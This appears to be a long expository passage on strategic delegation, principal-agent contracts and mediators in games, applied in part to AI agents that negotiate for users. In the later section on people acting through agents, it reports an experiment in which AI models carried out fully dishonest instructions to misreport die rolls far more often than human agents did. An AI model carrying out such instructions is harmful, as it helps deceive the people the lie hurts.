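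These rates probably overstate how well the mechanism works. The typical punishment schedule paid agents about as much as the normal one, so they often had little to gain by lying. Even so, about a quarter of the report pairs conflicted, and the agents lost that principal's payments each time.

Human agents didn't clearly make the results less efficient. In the game with 60, the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total, occurred 37.5% of the time with human agents and 33.1% with computerised ones, compared with 25% by chance. In the game with 90, efficient outcomes occurred 61.1% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Efficient outcomes were also common in an earlier experiment with human principals, computerised agents and simple payments (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020, *Games played through agents in the laboratory*).

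### What the principals can do

The simplest remedy is for the bakery and the bar to coordinate their offers. They can escape the bad equilibrium by agreeing to make serious offers for the afternoon, or by announcing their offers one after the other. Prat and Rustichini prove in *Sequential Common Agency* that every equilibrium is efficient when offers are made in sequence, and that in the most natural equilibria the principals do better and the agent worse than in the truthful equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the bakery goes first, it can offer $1 for the afternoon and nothing else. Moving the opening to the evening would then cost the bar $1 and gain it only $1, so the bar offers nothing. The bakery still keeps $4, but the bar now keeps $6 and the caretaker gets $1.

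The neighbours with the tree do better if they appoint one paymaster, who offers the contractor $60 and charges each of them half. Each neighbour's expected gain rises from $13.33 to $15, and the contractor's from $6.67 to $15. In the example with hidden effort, a single paymaster would also raise the agent's share of output from 1/3 back to 1/2. But the principals must agree on what the paymaster should aim for, and each has a reason to understate its own gain so that the others pay more. If the principals are rival firms, pooling their offers may also make them an illegal cartel.

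Principals can instead divide the decisions. In a model without payments, Feng finds equilibria where one principal offers a short list of broad regimes and the other lets the agent adjust the details within each. One of Feng's examples is a federal regulator that sets the general regime while state agencies handle local conditions.

Giving each principal its own agents separates the principals more completely, but it doesn't help much if the agents' work still affects other principals. Roberson (2026) studies principals who each design incentives for their own team. One principal's contract can change whether members of another team want to follow their own contracts, and the game between the principals may then have no equilibrium.

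## Giving an agent aims that differ from its principal's

When every principal has its own agent, a contract with one agent also influences the others, who adapt to the behaviour they expect from that agent. A principal can therefore gain by appointing an agent whose aims differ from its own, as Schelling's second mover did by handing the move to a third person. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it may leave all the principals worse off if they all do it.

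### Two owners who reward sales

The standard example has two firms, each with an owner and a manager. John Vickers explored it in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) worked out which contracts the owners would choose, and Steven Sklivas published a similar model the same year.

Suppose both firms make the same product for $30 a unit, and the price is $60 minus their total output. The owners announce how they will pay their managers, and the managers then choose outputs. The owners care only about profit but can also reward revenue:

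manager's objective = α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue

Costs enter this formula only through profit, so the manager acts as if each unit cost α × $30. With α = 0.8, that cost is $24, so the manager produces more than the owner would. If the rival makes q₂ units, the manager's best output is (60 − 30α − q₂)/2. Each extra unit from one firm therefore leads the other to cut its output by half a unit, and an aggressive manager is valuable because of this cut.

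| Arrangement | Condition for the first firm's output | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers maximise profit | 30 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0 | 10 | $100 |
| Owners choose contracts strategically | 30 − 2q₁ − q₂ + ½q₁ = 0 | 12 | $72 |
| Firms maximise joint profit | 30 − 2q₁ − 2q₂ = 0 | 7.5 | $112.50 |

In the first row, 30 − 2q₁ − q₂ is what another unit adds to the firm's profit if the rival doesn't react. An owner choosing a contract also counts the rival's reaction. If the rival makes half a unit less, the price rises by 50 cents on each of the firm's q₁ units, which adds ½q₁. The last row instead subtracts a further q₂, the amount the extra unit costs the other firm.

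The owners reach the second row by setting α = 0.8. If they can choose only between that contract and pay based only on profit, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists the first owner's profit first.

| | Second owner rewards profit | Second owner also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| First owner rewards profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First owner also rewards sales | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

The firms that understated their costs to their learning agents were in the same position, with outputs twice as large.

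Customers gain from the owners' rivalry, because the price falls from $40 to $36. Fershtman and Judd also show that if one firm has lower costs, its share of production rises, which makes the industry more efficient. Whether strategic delegation lowers welfare therefore depends on whether welfare includes the customers' gains.

Owners could avoid the trap by ordering their managers to make exactly 10 units, since a rival's contract can't influence a manager who has no choice. Fershtman and Judd doubt that they would, because owners hire managers partly to respond to changes in demand and costs that the owners can't see. The distortion depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it has no reason to distort its manager's aims. With two firms, each owner makes its manager act as if a unit cost $6 less than it does, and with ten firms like these, the reduction would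 be about $2.70.

### Softer agents in a price war

The result changes if the firms compete on price. Suppose their products differ, and each firm sells 33 units, minus two for every dollar of its own markup over cost, plus one for every dollar of its rival's markup. Managers who maximise profit charge a markup of $11, sell 22 units and earn $242. If one firm raises its price, the other responds by raising its own, so each owner wants a less aggressive manager.

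In equilibrium, each owner makes its manager act as if a unit cost $1.50 more than it does. Markups rise to $12, so customers pay more. Each firm sells 21 units and earns $252, which is more than it would earn if both managers maximised their own firm's profit, but less than the $272.25 it would earn if the firms maximised joint profit.

An owner therefore has to know how rivals will react before deciding which way to distort an agent's aims. The owner should appoint an aggressive agent if rivals respond to higher output by cutting their own, and a gentle one if they respond to a higher price by raising theirs.

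### Contracts that make restraint an equilibrium

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, allow more general contracts than pay based on profit and revenue. They prove that if everyone can see the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so nobody relies on an empty threat.

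*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* (Merzoni, 2008) describes contracts in which the agent's pay rises with the principal's payoff up to a target and then stays flat. In the duopoly where firms choose outputs, each owner could set a target of $112.50.

If both managers make 7.5 units, both receive the highest possible pay. No other pair of outputs achieves this, because the firms can't earn more than $225 in total. There are other equilibria, such as making 10 units each, but in all of them at least one manager earns less and neither earns more. If the managers avoid an equilibrium when another would be a Pareto improvement for them, they will make 7.5 units each.

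An owner who switches to a more aggressive contract gains nothing:

- If the rival firm still earns $112.50, at most $112.50 of the possible $225 is left.
- If the rival firm misses its target, its manager's pay depends on profit again, so the manager maximises profit. The aggressive owner then does best with an output of 15, which also earns $112.50.

The flat part of the contract keeps a manager from trying to take more than the target, and the rising part makes the manager compete if the other firm stops cooperating.

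But the flat part is also a weakness. If one firm makes 7.5 units, the other firm's manager reaches the target with any output between 7.5 and 15. A manager who likes running a bigger business would make 15, and the first firm's profit would fall to $56.25. Merzoni argues that the result would therefore not hold under moral hazard. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, avoids the problem with contracts that refer to each other.

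Visible contracts can also support bad outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, show that any outcome, efficient or not, can be an equilibrium if each principal gets at least what it can guarantee itself. Contracts based on a firm's own profit and revenue can make its manager more or less aggressive, but can't change how strongly the manager responds to the rival's output. If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, an owner can adjust both, and the model no longer gives the single prediction of 12 units. The owners still have to agree on which outcome to aim for. Fershtman and Judd add that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit may be illegal, because its purpose is so clearly collusive.

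### Contracts that rivals can't see

All these results assume that the other side knows the agent's contract. Suppose the contracts are private and everyone expects each firm to make 12 units. If one owner secretly tells its manager to maximise profit, the manager makes 9 units and the owner earns $81 instead of $72, because the rival doesn't know to react. Each owner has the same incentive, which disappears only when both firms make 10 units, as they would if the owners ran them in person.

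Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, makes this argument generally. Unseen contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged if two conditions hold:

- Everyone knows that a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as motivating effort.
- The principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. A contract written to motivate an agent or limit its risk may then, as a side effect, commit the agent to behaving in a certain way. For example, a firm may pay a cautious salesperson only a small share of each deal to limit the salesperson's risk. Rivals who know this is normal can predict, without seeing the contract, that the salesperson won't fight hard for a sale.

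### Hiring an agent as a signal

Katz's result compares Nash equilibria, which can include empty threats. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies games in which players move in turn and one of them can openly hire an agent whose contract stays secret. In the paper's example, a buyer makes a seller either a low offer, worth $5 to the buyer and $1 to the seller, or a high offer, worth $1 to the buyer and $5 to the seller. If the seller refuses, both get nothing.

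A seller who bargains in person accepts either offer, so the buyer makes the low one, $1. The seller would like to hire a tough agent under a contract that pays the agent only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. A buyer who could see this contract would make the high offer.

A buyer who can't see the agent's contract doesn't know whether it is tough or weak, where a weak contract pays the agent for accepting any offer. A low offer earns the buyer $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns $1 from either. A buyer who believes the agent has at least a one in five chance of being weak therefore makes the low offer. This belief supports an equilibrium in which the seller doesn't hire an agent.

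Koçkesen and Ok consider the belief unreasonable. Hiring takes money and thought, and a seller gains nothing by paying an agent to accept what the seller would have accepted anyway. A buyer who meets an agent should therefore conclude that the contract is tough and offer $5. Hiring the agent is then worthwhile as long as the total cost is below $4.

They prove a more general version for games with two players who can see all earlier moves. It applies when the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the other player makes no empty threats and the delegating player gets more than they would by bargaining in person. If an agent is cheap enough and the players' beliefs meet a reasonableness condition, the delegating player always hires one. The argument depends on hiring being a deliberate and costly choice. If everyone uses agents for convenience, the other player learns little about an agent's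 contract from meeting the agent.

### Renegotiation

A tough contract also has to remain in force after the buyer makes a low offer. Refusing that offer costs the seller $1, so the seller and the agent can both gain by cancelling the contract, accepting the offer and sharing the dollar. A buyer who expects this makes the low offer.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, show that hiding the buyer's offer from the seller can restore the commitment. In their version, a low offer is worth $1 to the seller and a high one $2. The agent collects this money and must give the seller $2 after accepting or 50 cents after refusing. The seller sees only whether the agent accepts.

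The agent refuses a low offer because accepting would cost it $1 and refusing costs only 50 cents. Accepting a high offer costs it nothing. If the agent asks to hand over less because the offer was low, the seller can't check this, suspects that the offer was high, and insists on $2. A buyer who expects the agent to refuse a low offer then makes a high one.

This doesn't work in every game. Suppose two people want to meet, and the first chooses between the park and the museum. Meeting at the park is worth $2 to the first person and $1 to the second, and meeting at the museum is worth $1 to the first and $2 to the second. The second person sends an agent who is supposed to go to the museum whatever the first person chooses. Under the contract, the agent pays $2 for going to the museum and at least $3 for going to the park.

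If the first person goes to the park, the agent can offer to pay $2.50 wherever it ends up. The second person prefers this to $2 without needing to know where the first person went, and the agent loses $1.50 instead of $2. The second person accepts, the agent goes to the park, and the threat to stay away fails. Hiding the first move helps only if the agent can't propose a deal that the principal would accept in every case.

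Friction in renegotiation can also protect a commitment. Polo and Tedeschi consider secret side payments that lose some value in transfer, with larger payments losing more. Contracts with a sharp change in pay at the agreed outcome can then make every secret renegotiation unprofitable, even if the losses are tiny.

Renegotiation that everyone can observe may help the owners cooperate. In Merzoni's model, a manager accepts a contract that pays at least as much as the manager's outside option only when both firms show restraint. If the other owner writes an aggressive contract, the manager would lose by staying and threatens to quit. Both firms then renegotiate and compete, which in the duopoly above means each produces 12 units and earns a profit of $72. Neither owner wants to trigger this, so they can sustain profits of $112.50 each without openly agreeing to collude.

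### Reluctant negotiators

Principals have a reason to choose negotiators who don't much want a deal. The economist Bård Harstad found that side payments strengthen this incentive, because a reluctant negotiator can demand compensation.

Suppose two towns may clean up the river between them, which is worth $60 million to each. They appoint negotiators before learning the cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $120 million. The negotiators divide the cost so that both gain equally by their own valuations, d₁ and d₂. The first town's expected gain, in millions, is:

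expected gain = [60(d₁ + d₂) − ½(d₁ − d₂)(d₁ + d₂) − ¼(d₁ + d₂)²] / 120

Appointing a negotiator who values the clean-up less (a lower d₁) reduces the town's share of the cost but makes a deal less likely. In equilibrium, each town appoints someone who values the clean-up at only $30 million. The negotiators agree only if the cost is below $60 million, which happens half the time, although the clean-up is always worth its cost. Each town expects to gain $22.5 million, compared with $30 million if both appointed negotiators who shared their values.

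A rule that splits any cost equally would remove the problem, because a town could no longer reduce its share by appointing a reluctant negotiator. But it works badly if the towns value the clean-up very differently. If the clean-up is worth $100 million to one town and $20 million to the other, the second town refuses whenever the total cost exceeds $40 million, so the clean-up happens only a third of the time. It happens half the time when the towns can make side payments, even though they choose their negotiators strategically.

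Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI to make it easier to choose a negotiator's preferences. A town can appoint only from the people available, whereas users may be able to set an AI agent's preferences quite freely. They warn of a race to the bottom in which users make their agents ever tougher and destroy the gains from agreement. However, if a user can secretly change an agent's instructions, the other side has no reason to believe that the agent is tough, which is the problem Katz described. For the toughness to be credible, something outside the user's control must make the instructions visible and hard to change.

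### People who act through agents

In experiments, acting through an agent changes people's behaviour in ways these models leave out. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers got a larger share when they used an agent, apparently because a responder who refused a low offer would also have deprived a blameless agent of pay. This advantage doesn't require the agent to have different aims from the proposer.

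Programming an agent can make people more generous. De Melo and colleagues found that people bargained more fairly when they programmed an agent to act for them than when they bargained directly. In another experiment, participants cooperated more when they programmed self-driving cars than when they drove themselves. The researchers attribute this to planning ahead, which makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent.

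Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a collective-risk game. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of losing it all. If the players split the 120 equally, each keeps 20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 4 on average. But a player who contributes nothing while the others reach the target keeps all 40.

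Groups reached the target more often when the players chose a ready-made agent or programmed one than when they played in person. Strategic delegation is an unlikely explanation, because the players had no visible contracts they could use to influence each other. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that the agents worked as commitments against the players' own later impulses. Someone who sees others contribute little in the first round may get angry and stop contributing, but an agent follows its program. In a later experiment, players could revise their programs, but they still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing in person did.

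Although the agents succeeded, Han and colleagues report that the players' final earnings were very unequal and that most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves. A principal may therefore reject an agent even if it makes the group more successful.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that delegating to a machine made people less honest. Participants could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, and 12–16% when they only had to set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

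People who ask a machine for profit can leave it to decide whether to lie, but those who write its reporting rule have to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling it to report a 2 as a 6. Users in the collective-risk game could not leave the choice to their agents either, because programming an agent meant deciding how much it would contribute. It also matters whether the agent obeys, since one that refuses to lie protects everyone the lie would hurt. When Köbis and colleagues let participants instruct agents in ordinary language, AI models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

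People may also treat somebody else's agent worse than they would treat its principal. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which participants cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other humans and readily exploited agents they expected to cooperate. A rival can exploit a restrained manager in the duopoly too. If everyone knows that one manager will make 7.5 units whatever the rival does, the rival makes 11.25 units and earns about $127, while the restrained manager's firm earns about $84.

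## Bringing in a third party to change the game

When two owners each reward sales to influence the other's manager, both end up with less profit. An outsider can sometimes prevent this by changing what the principals may choose, what they earn or what they know. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) argues that such a mediator should act early, while the principals are still deciding which agents to use. The paper models this decision as a game in which each principal picks an agent, including its AI model, instructions and tools. Each principal's payoff is what it expects from the agents' interaction, minus the cost of running its own agent.

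### Choosing agents for a negotiation

In one of their examples, recast here as a supplier negotiating with a retailer, each side can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The retailer can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The table lists the supplier's payoff first.

| | Supplier: strong | Supplier: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Retailer: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
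| Retailer: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Retailer: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Choosing the cheap model is a dominant strategy for the supplier, and choosing the cheap model with the tool is dominant for the retailer. They therefore get 3.90 each in the only equilibrium, although they would get 3.91 and 4.23 if both chose the strong model without the tool.

The tool mostly moves money from one side to the other. When both models are cheap, it raises the value of the deal from 10 to 10.24 but costs 0.91 to run. The retailer buys it anyway because it raises the retailer's share of the deal from 45% to 53%.

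If the platform that hosts the negotiation bans the tool, the ban changes what the other side expects, unlike a limit that a principal sets for its own agent. Both sides still use cheap models, but they now get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table, but the retailer loses 0.05. If the platform also banned the cheap models, neither side would lose, but the total would be only 8.14 and the supplier would gain only 0.01.

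A ban also requires the platform to control which tools the agents use. The retailer might look up the market price privately before the negotiation and put it in the agent's instructions. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that banning legitimate tools can discourage innovation.

### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a mediator that can't fine players or change the rules, but can promise them money depending on what they all do. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. An outcome has a k-implementation if promises can make such players choose it and the mediator then has to pay at most k.

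Madmon and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two firms choosing a format for their agents' messages. The large firm has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language, while the small firm has a weaker model and prefers a structured format. If they choose different formats, their agents misunderstand each other. The large firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Small firm: language | Small firm: structured |
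|---|---|---|
| Large firm: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Large firm: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

There are two equilibria, one where both firms choose language and one where both choose the structured format, so each firm may hold out for the one it prefers. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses language when the other chooses the structured format. With this promise, the large firm gets 6 from language and 3 from the structured format if the small firm chooses the structured format, and 5 and −2 if the small firm chooses language. The small firm gets 6 from language and 5 from the structured format if the large firm chooses the structured format, and 3 and −2 if the large firm chooses language. Language is now dominant for both firms, so they both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

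Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cheapest way to implement an outcome in a finite game costs:

k = sum over all players of (best payoff from changing only one's own choice − payoff in the outcome)

Every term is zero in a Nash equilibrium, so an outcome costs nothing to implement exactly when it is an equilibrium. Some other outcomes cost little. In the supplier's negotiation, implementing cheap models without the tool costs just 0.05, the amount the retailer gives up by forgoing the tool, and raises the total by 0.67. The mediator must also promise the retailer slightly more than 0.23 in case the supplier picks the strong model, but it never has to pay this. The supplier gains as much as under the ban, and the retailer no longer loses. Implementing strong models without the tool would cost (4.84 − 3.91) + (5.04 − 4.23) = 1.74 and raise the total by only 0.34.

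The promise works only if the mediator can observe what everyone chose and the players trust it to pay. A platform that already bills both firms for computing can probably do this, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody who could fill this role. The mediator also needs the money or the reputation to back the promise, even though it expects never to pay. If the large firm doubts that the bonus exists, language is no longer a dominant strategy.

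A promised bonus can also be too large. If the bonus in the format game were above 12, the firms could choose different formats on purpose and share the money. Monderer and Tennenholtz's example has this flaw. Two agents choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4, and sharing a server halves its value to each user. The mediator promises the first agent 10 if both use the fast server and the second agent 10 if both use the slow one. The first agent's dominant strategy is then to use the fast server and the second's is to use the slow one, for a total of 10. But if they collude to share the fast server, they collect 16, including the bonus. Bonuses just above 1 for the first agent and 4 for the second would create the same dominant strategies without making collusion worthwhile.

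### Recommendations and information

The bonus in the format game leads to an outcome that favours the large firm. To treat the firms equally, the mediator can toss a fair coin and recommend either language to both or the structured format to both. If a firm expects the other to obey, it gets 5 or 3 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. The recommendations therefore form a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each firm's expected payoff is 4, and the two payoffs always total 8.

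Without a mediator, the firms can get equal payoffs in equilibrium only by randomising separately. The large firm then chooses language with probability 7/12 and the small firm with probability 5/12. They choose different formats 51% of the time, and the expected total is:

(70/144) × 8 − (74/144) × 4 = 11/6

Private recommendations can do better than a public coin toss. Suppose two firms' agents use the same data feed, and each can query it lightly or heavily. If both query lightly, each gets 6. If only one queries heavily, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both query heavily, the feed crashes and they get nothing. The mediator picks one of three outcomes at random: light use by both, heavy use by only the first firm, or heavy use by only the second. It then tells each firm only whether its own use should be light or heavy.

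If the mediator tells a firm to go light, the firm knows that the other is equally likely to go light or heavy, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from switching. If the mediator tells it to go heavy, it knows that the other will go light, so it gets 7 from obeying and would get 6 from switching. Each firm expects 5 overall, compared with 4.5 if a coin toss decides which of them goes heavy.

A mediator that knows something the principals don't can also choose what to reveal, which economists call information design. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, several developers try to tune their agents to a user's taste, but only the platform knows that taste. The platform wants the agents to suit the user on average but also to differ from each other. It gives each developer a recommendation that mixes the user's taste with random noise designed to cancel out across developers. Each developer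 still does best by following the recommendation.

But whoever controls the information can use it selfishly. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) discusses a seller who commits in advance to a rule for recommending products. Suppose a product costs $1 and is worth $2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and one in three is good. Nobody would buy without more information. If the seller recommends every good item and half of the bad ones, a recommended item is worth $1 on average, just enough for people to buy it. The seller sells two-thirds of the stock, and the buyers gain nothing on average.

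### Mediators who act for the players

Recommendations can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better for each player whatever the mediator recommends. But a mediator can help if it acts for the players, as in the bicycle game. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) gives an example in which the mediator cooperates only if both players let it choose for them.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Hand over |
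|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Hand over | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Handing over is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also hands over. Two players who hand over have no reason to back out, alone or together, since no outcome gives both of them more than 4. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together.

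In larger games, such groups are harder to deter. Suppose two players who work together earn 6 each, and anyone without a partner earns nothing. With four players, the mediator can put everyone in a pair. With three, it can at best rotate the pairs so that everyone averages 4, but any two players would then leave and earn 6 each.

Tennenholtz reports that in symmetric games, where all the players are in the same position, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and deter every group of up to k players if k! (1 × 2 × … × k) divides the number of players. The Israeli parliament has 120 members, so in a symmetric game between them a mediator could deter groups of up to five. If k! doesn't divide the number of players, the mediator may fail. If a symmetric game is also balanced, which roughly means that the players can share the gains so that no group would do better on its own, the mediator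 can deter groups of every size.

A mediator needs very little information to deter single players from deviating. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, it only needs to know which players have let it choose for them, provided that nobody can pretend to do so and then act independently. It may need more information to deter groups. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different information and find a class that can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that groups have no reason to abandon.

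Players may still not use the mediator, because if both expect the other to defect, neither gains by being the only one to hand over their choice. *CoopEval* had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In each game, the models proposed mediators and voted on which to use, then decided whether to hand over their choice to it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one.

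Much of the remaining shortfall came from two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to hand over. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that handing over was best but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable, and it scored only 0.24. In a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned more, the average rose to 1.00.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared five interventions on six models in 1,535 games, and a mediator helped the most. It raised the models' score for choosing the outcome with the highest total payoff from 0.62 to 0.93, while their score for choosing an equilibrium fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that followed the mediator against their own interest, and a principal might train its agent not to do that.

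### A test on bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their approach to data from Shapira and colleagues, who had 13 language models bargain in pairs over how to divide a sum of money. Two principals each choose a model, knowing only its average results. In the only equilibrium, the side that makes the first offer chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One mediator is a platform that offers only Google's Gemini models. This restriction raises welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also removes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays, there is another equilibrium in which both sides choose it and welfare is lower than with no restriction.

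The other mediator leaves every model available. It draws a pair of models at random from a short list, recommends one to each side, and gives the two sides vouchers that are valid only if both follow their recommendations. Welfare rises by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

| Mediator | Total payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | |
| Restricted catalogue | 0.082 | +11% |
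| Recommendations with vouchers | 0.095 | +30% |
| Recommendations with vouchers, after their cost | 0.088 | +20% |

These percentages exaggerate the benefit, because Shapira and colleagues express payoffs relative to the average outcome. If the two sides together kept 90% of the money on average, for example, the vouchers would raise their total from about 97% to 99.5%, an improvement of only about 2%.

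The estimates are also noisy. Each pair of models played about 190 bargaining games, fewer than the 384 versions of the game that Shapira and colleagues defined. Three models were tied for best at making the first offer, so a little more data could change the equilibrium. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the payoffs average over versions with different stakes, deadlines and costs of delay. A platform would therefore need to repeat the exercise with current models and the kinds of deals its users make. The data support the claim that the choice of agents can be a game with an inefficient equilibrium more strongly than they support any particular catalogue.

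### Who controls the mediator and who loses

In the format game, the mediator can get the firms to match on either format for free. Each firm gains 2 if the mediator picks its favourite format, so each would pay up to 2 to influence the decision. A platform that sells AI models has a similar conflict of interest when it decides which models to allow. Madmon and Tennenholtz respond that mediators should explain their decisions and that researchers should develop ways to tell when mediation is needed, since markets sometimes correct themselves.

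A mediator can also raise the total while making someone worse off, as the ban on the retailer's tool did. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest allowing only Pareto improvements or penalising large individual losses. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator to which players can hand over their choice of move. It changes these players' moves only if none of them ends up worse off. In the paper's example, the mediator sends a diner to a restaurant with spare seats, which benefits him and another diner and harms nobody who handed over their choice. Players who choose for themselves don't have this protection, and neither do people outside the game, such as the makers of a banned tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz would add these outsiders to the model as players.

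Customers may be the outsiders with most to lose. Suppose a platform offers to set output for the two firms whose price is $60 minus their total output and whose unit cost is $30. If both firms sign up, it sets 7.5 units for each, and if only one does, it sets 10 for that firm. Each firm earns $112.50 if both sign up and at most $100 if it alone stays out, so both have reason to stay signed up. The platform works like the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it sustains a cartel, and customers pay $45 instead of $40.

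### When an intermediary cannot change the outcome

In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) ask which games have only one possible outcome even if the players can delegate to an intermediary. Their strong intermediary can make everyone else punish a player who opts out, even if this hurts the punishers. It can therefore sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against hostile opponents.

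A dominant strategy for every player isn't enough to rule this out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can guarantee only 1, so the intermediary can sustain cooperation at 4 each as well as defection. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a finite game has a single outcome under a strong intermediary if and only if its payoffs can be rescaled to meet three conditions:

- Every player gets 0 in that outcome.
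- Each player can guarantee at least 0 by playing their part in it, whatever the others do.
- In every other outcome, the players' total is below 0.

The conditions are sufficient because any other plan, even a random one, has an expected total below 0. At least one player would then expect less than 0 and refuse to delegate.

In their example, two drivers can each pay $10 to park or park illegally in one of ten places around a loop. An inspector starts at a random place and walks round until he finds a driver who hasn't paid. He fines that driver, and any other offender sees this and drives away. A driver who parks just after another offender on the inspector's route has only a one in ten chance of a fine, so paying is dominant only if the fine is above $100.

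But a fine just above $20 is enough to make paying to park the only outcome an intermediary can sustain. If both drivers cheat, their expected fines add up to more than $20, so at least one expects to lose more than $10 and would rather pay to park. If only one cheats, the inspector always catches that driver. A regulator may therefore be able to prevent coordinated cheating by punishing only one offender.

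A weak intermediary can coordinate the players but can't react when one opts out. Fewer plans survive in this case, because each player compares the plan with leaving while everyone else carries on as before. Suppose the platform that sets output for the two firms is weak. For each firm, take its profit under the platform's plan and subtract what it would earn by leaving and making 10 units. If total output under the plan is Q, the two differences add up to:

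−(Q − 20)²

Unless Q is 20, at least one firm would gain by leaving. For example, if the plan is for each firm to make 7.5 units, a firm that leaves earns $125 instead of $112.50. The platform can't move the price away from $40, even with a random plan.

A regulator could therefore stop this cartel by forbidding the platform to change one firm's output when the other leaves. But the same rule would disable the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma. That mediator defects on behalf of the remaining player if the other leaves, and this threat keeps both players from leaving.

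## Making binding agreements between principals or their agents

Players can also change a game without using a mediator if a court or computer system will enforce their promises. They can promise each other payments that depend on what everyone does, or make their own actions depend on what others have committed to. The theory is the same for principals who play in person and agents who share their principals' aims, so we call both players.

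### Paying each other to cooperate

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player promises to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. This money comes from the players themselves, unlike a mediator's bonuses. The arrows show how the promises change the payoffs.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
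|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 0, 0 | −2, 1 → −1, 0 |
| First defects | 1, −2 → 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

If both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. A player who defects against a cooperator used to gain 1 but now gains nothing, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but promises of slightly more than 1 would make cooperation dominant.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether players would choose to make such promises. In their example, two people can each spend $5 on a unit of a shared good. The first unit is worth $4 to each of them, and the second $3.

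| | Second contributes | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| First doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other $2 for contributing, both contributing is an equilibrium. But suppose the first player instead promises the second $1.01 for each contribution either player makes. The first player then does better by not contributing, whatever the second does, and the second gains a cent by contributing when the first does not. The first player therefore ends up with $2.99 instead of $2, and the total falls from $4 to $3.

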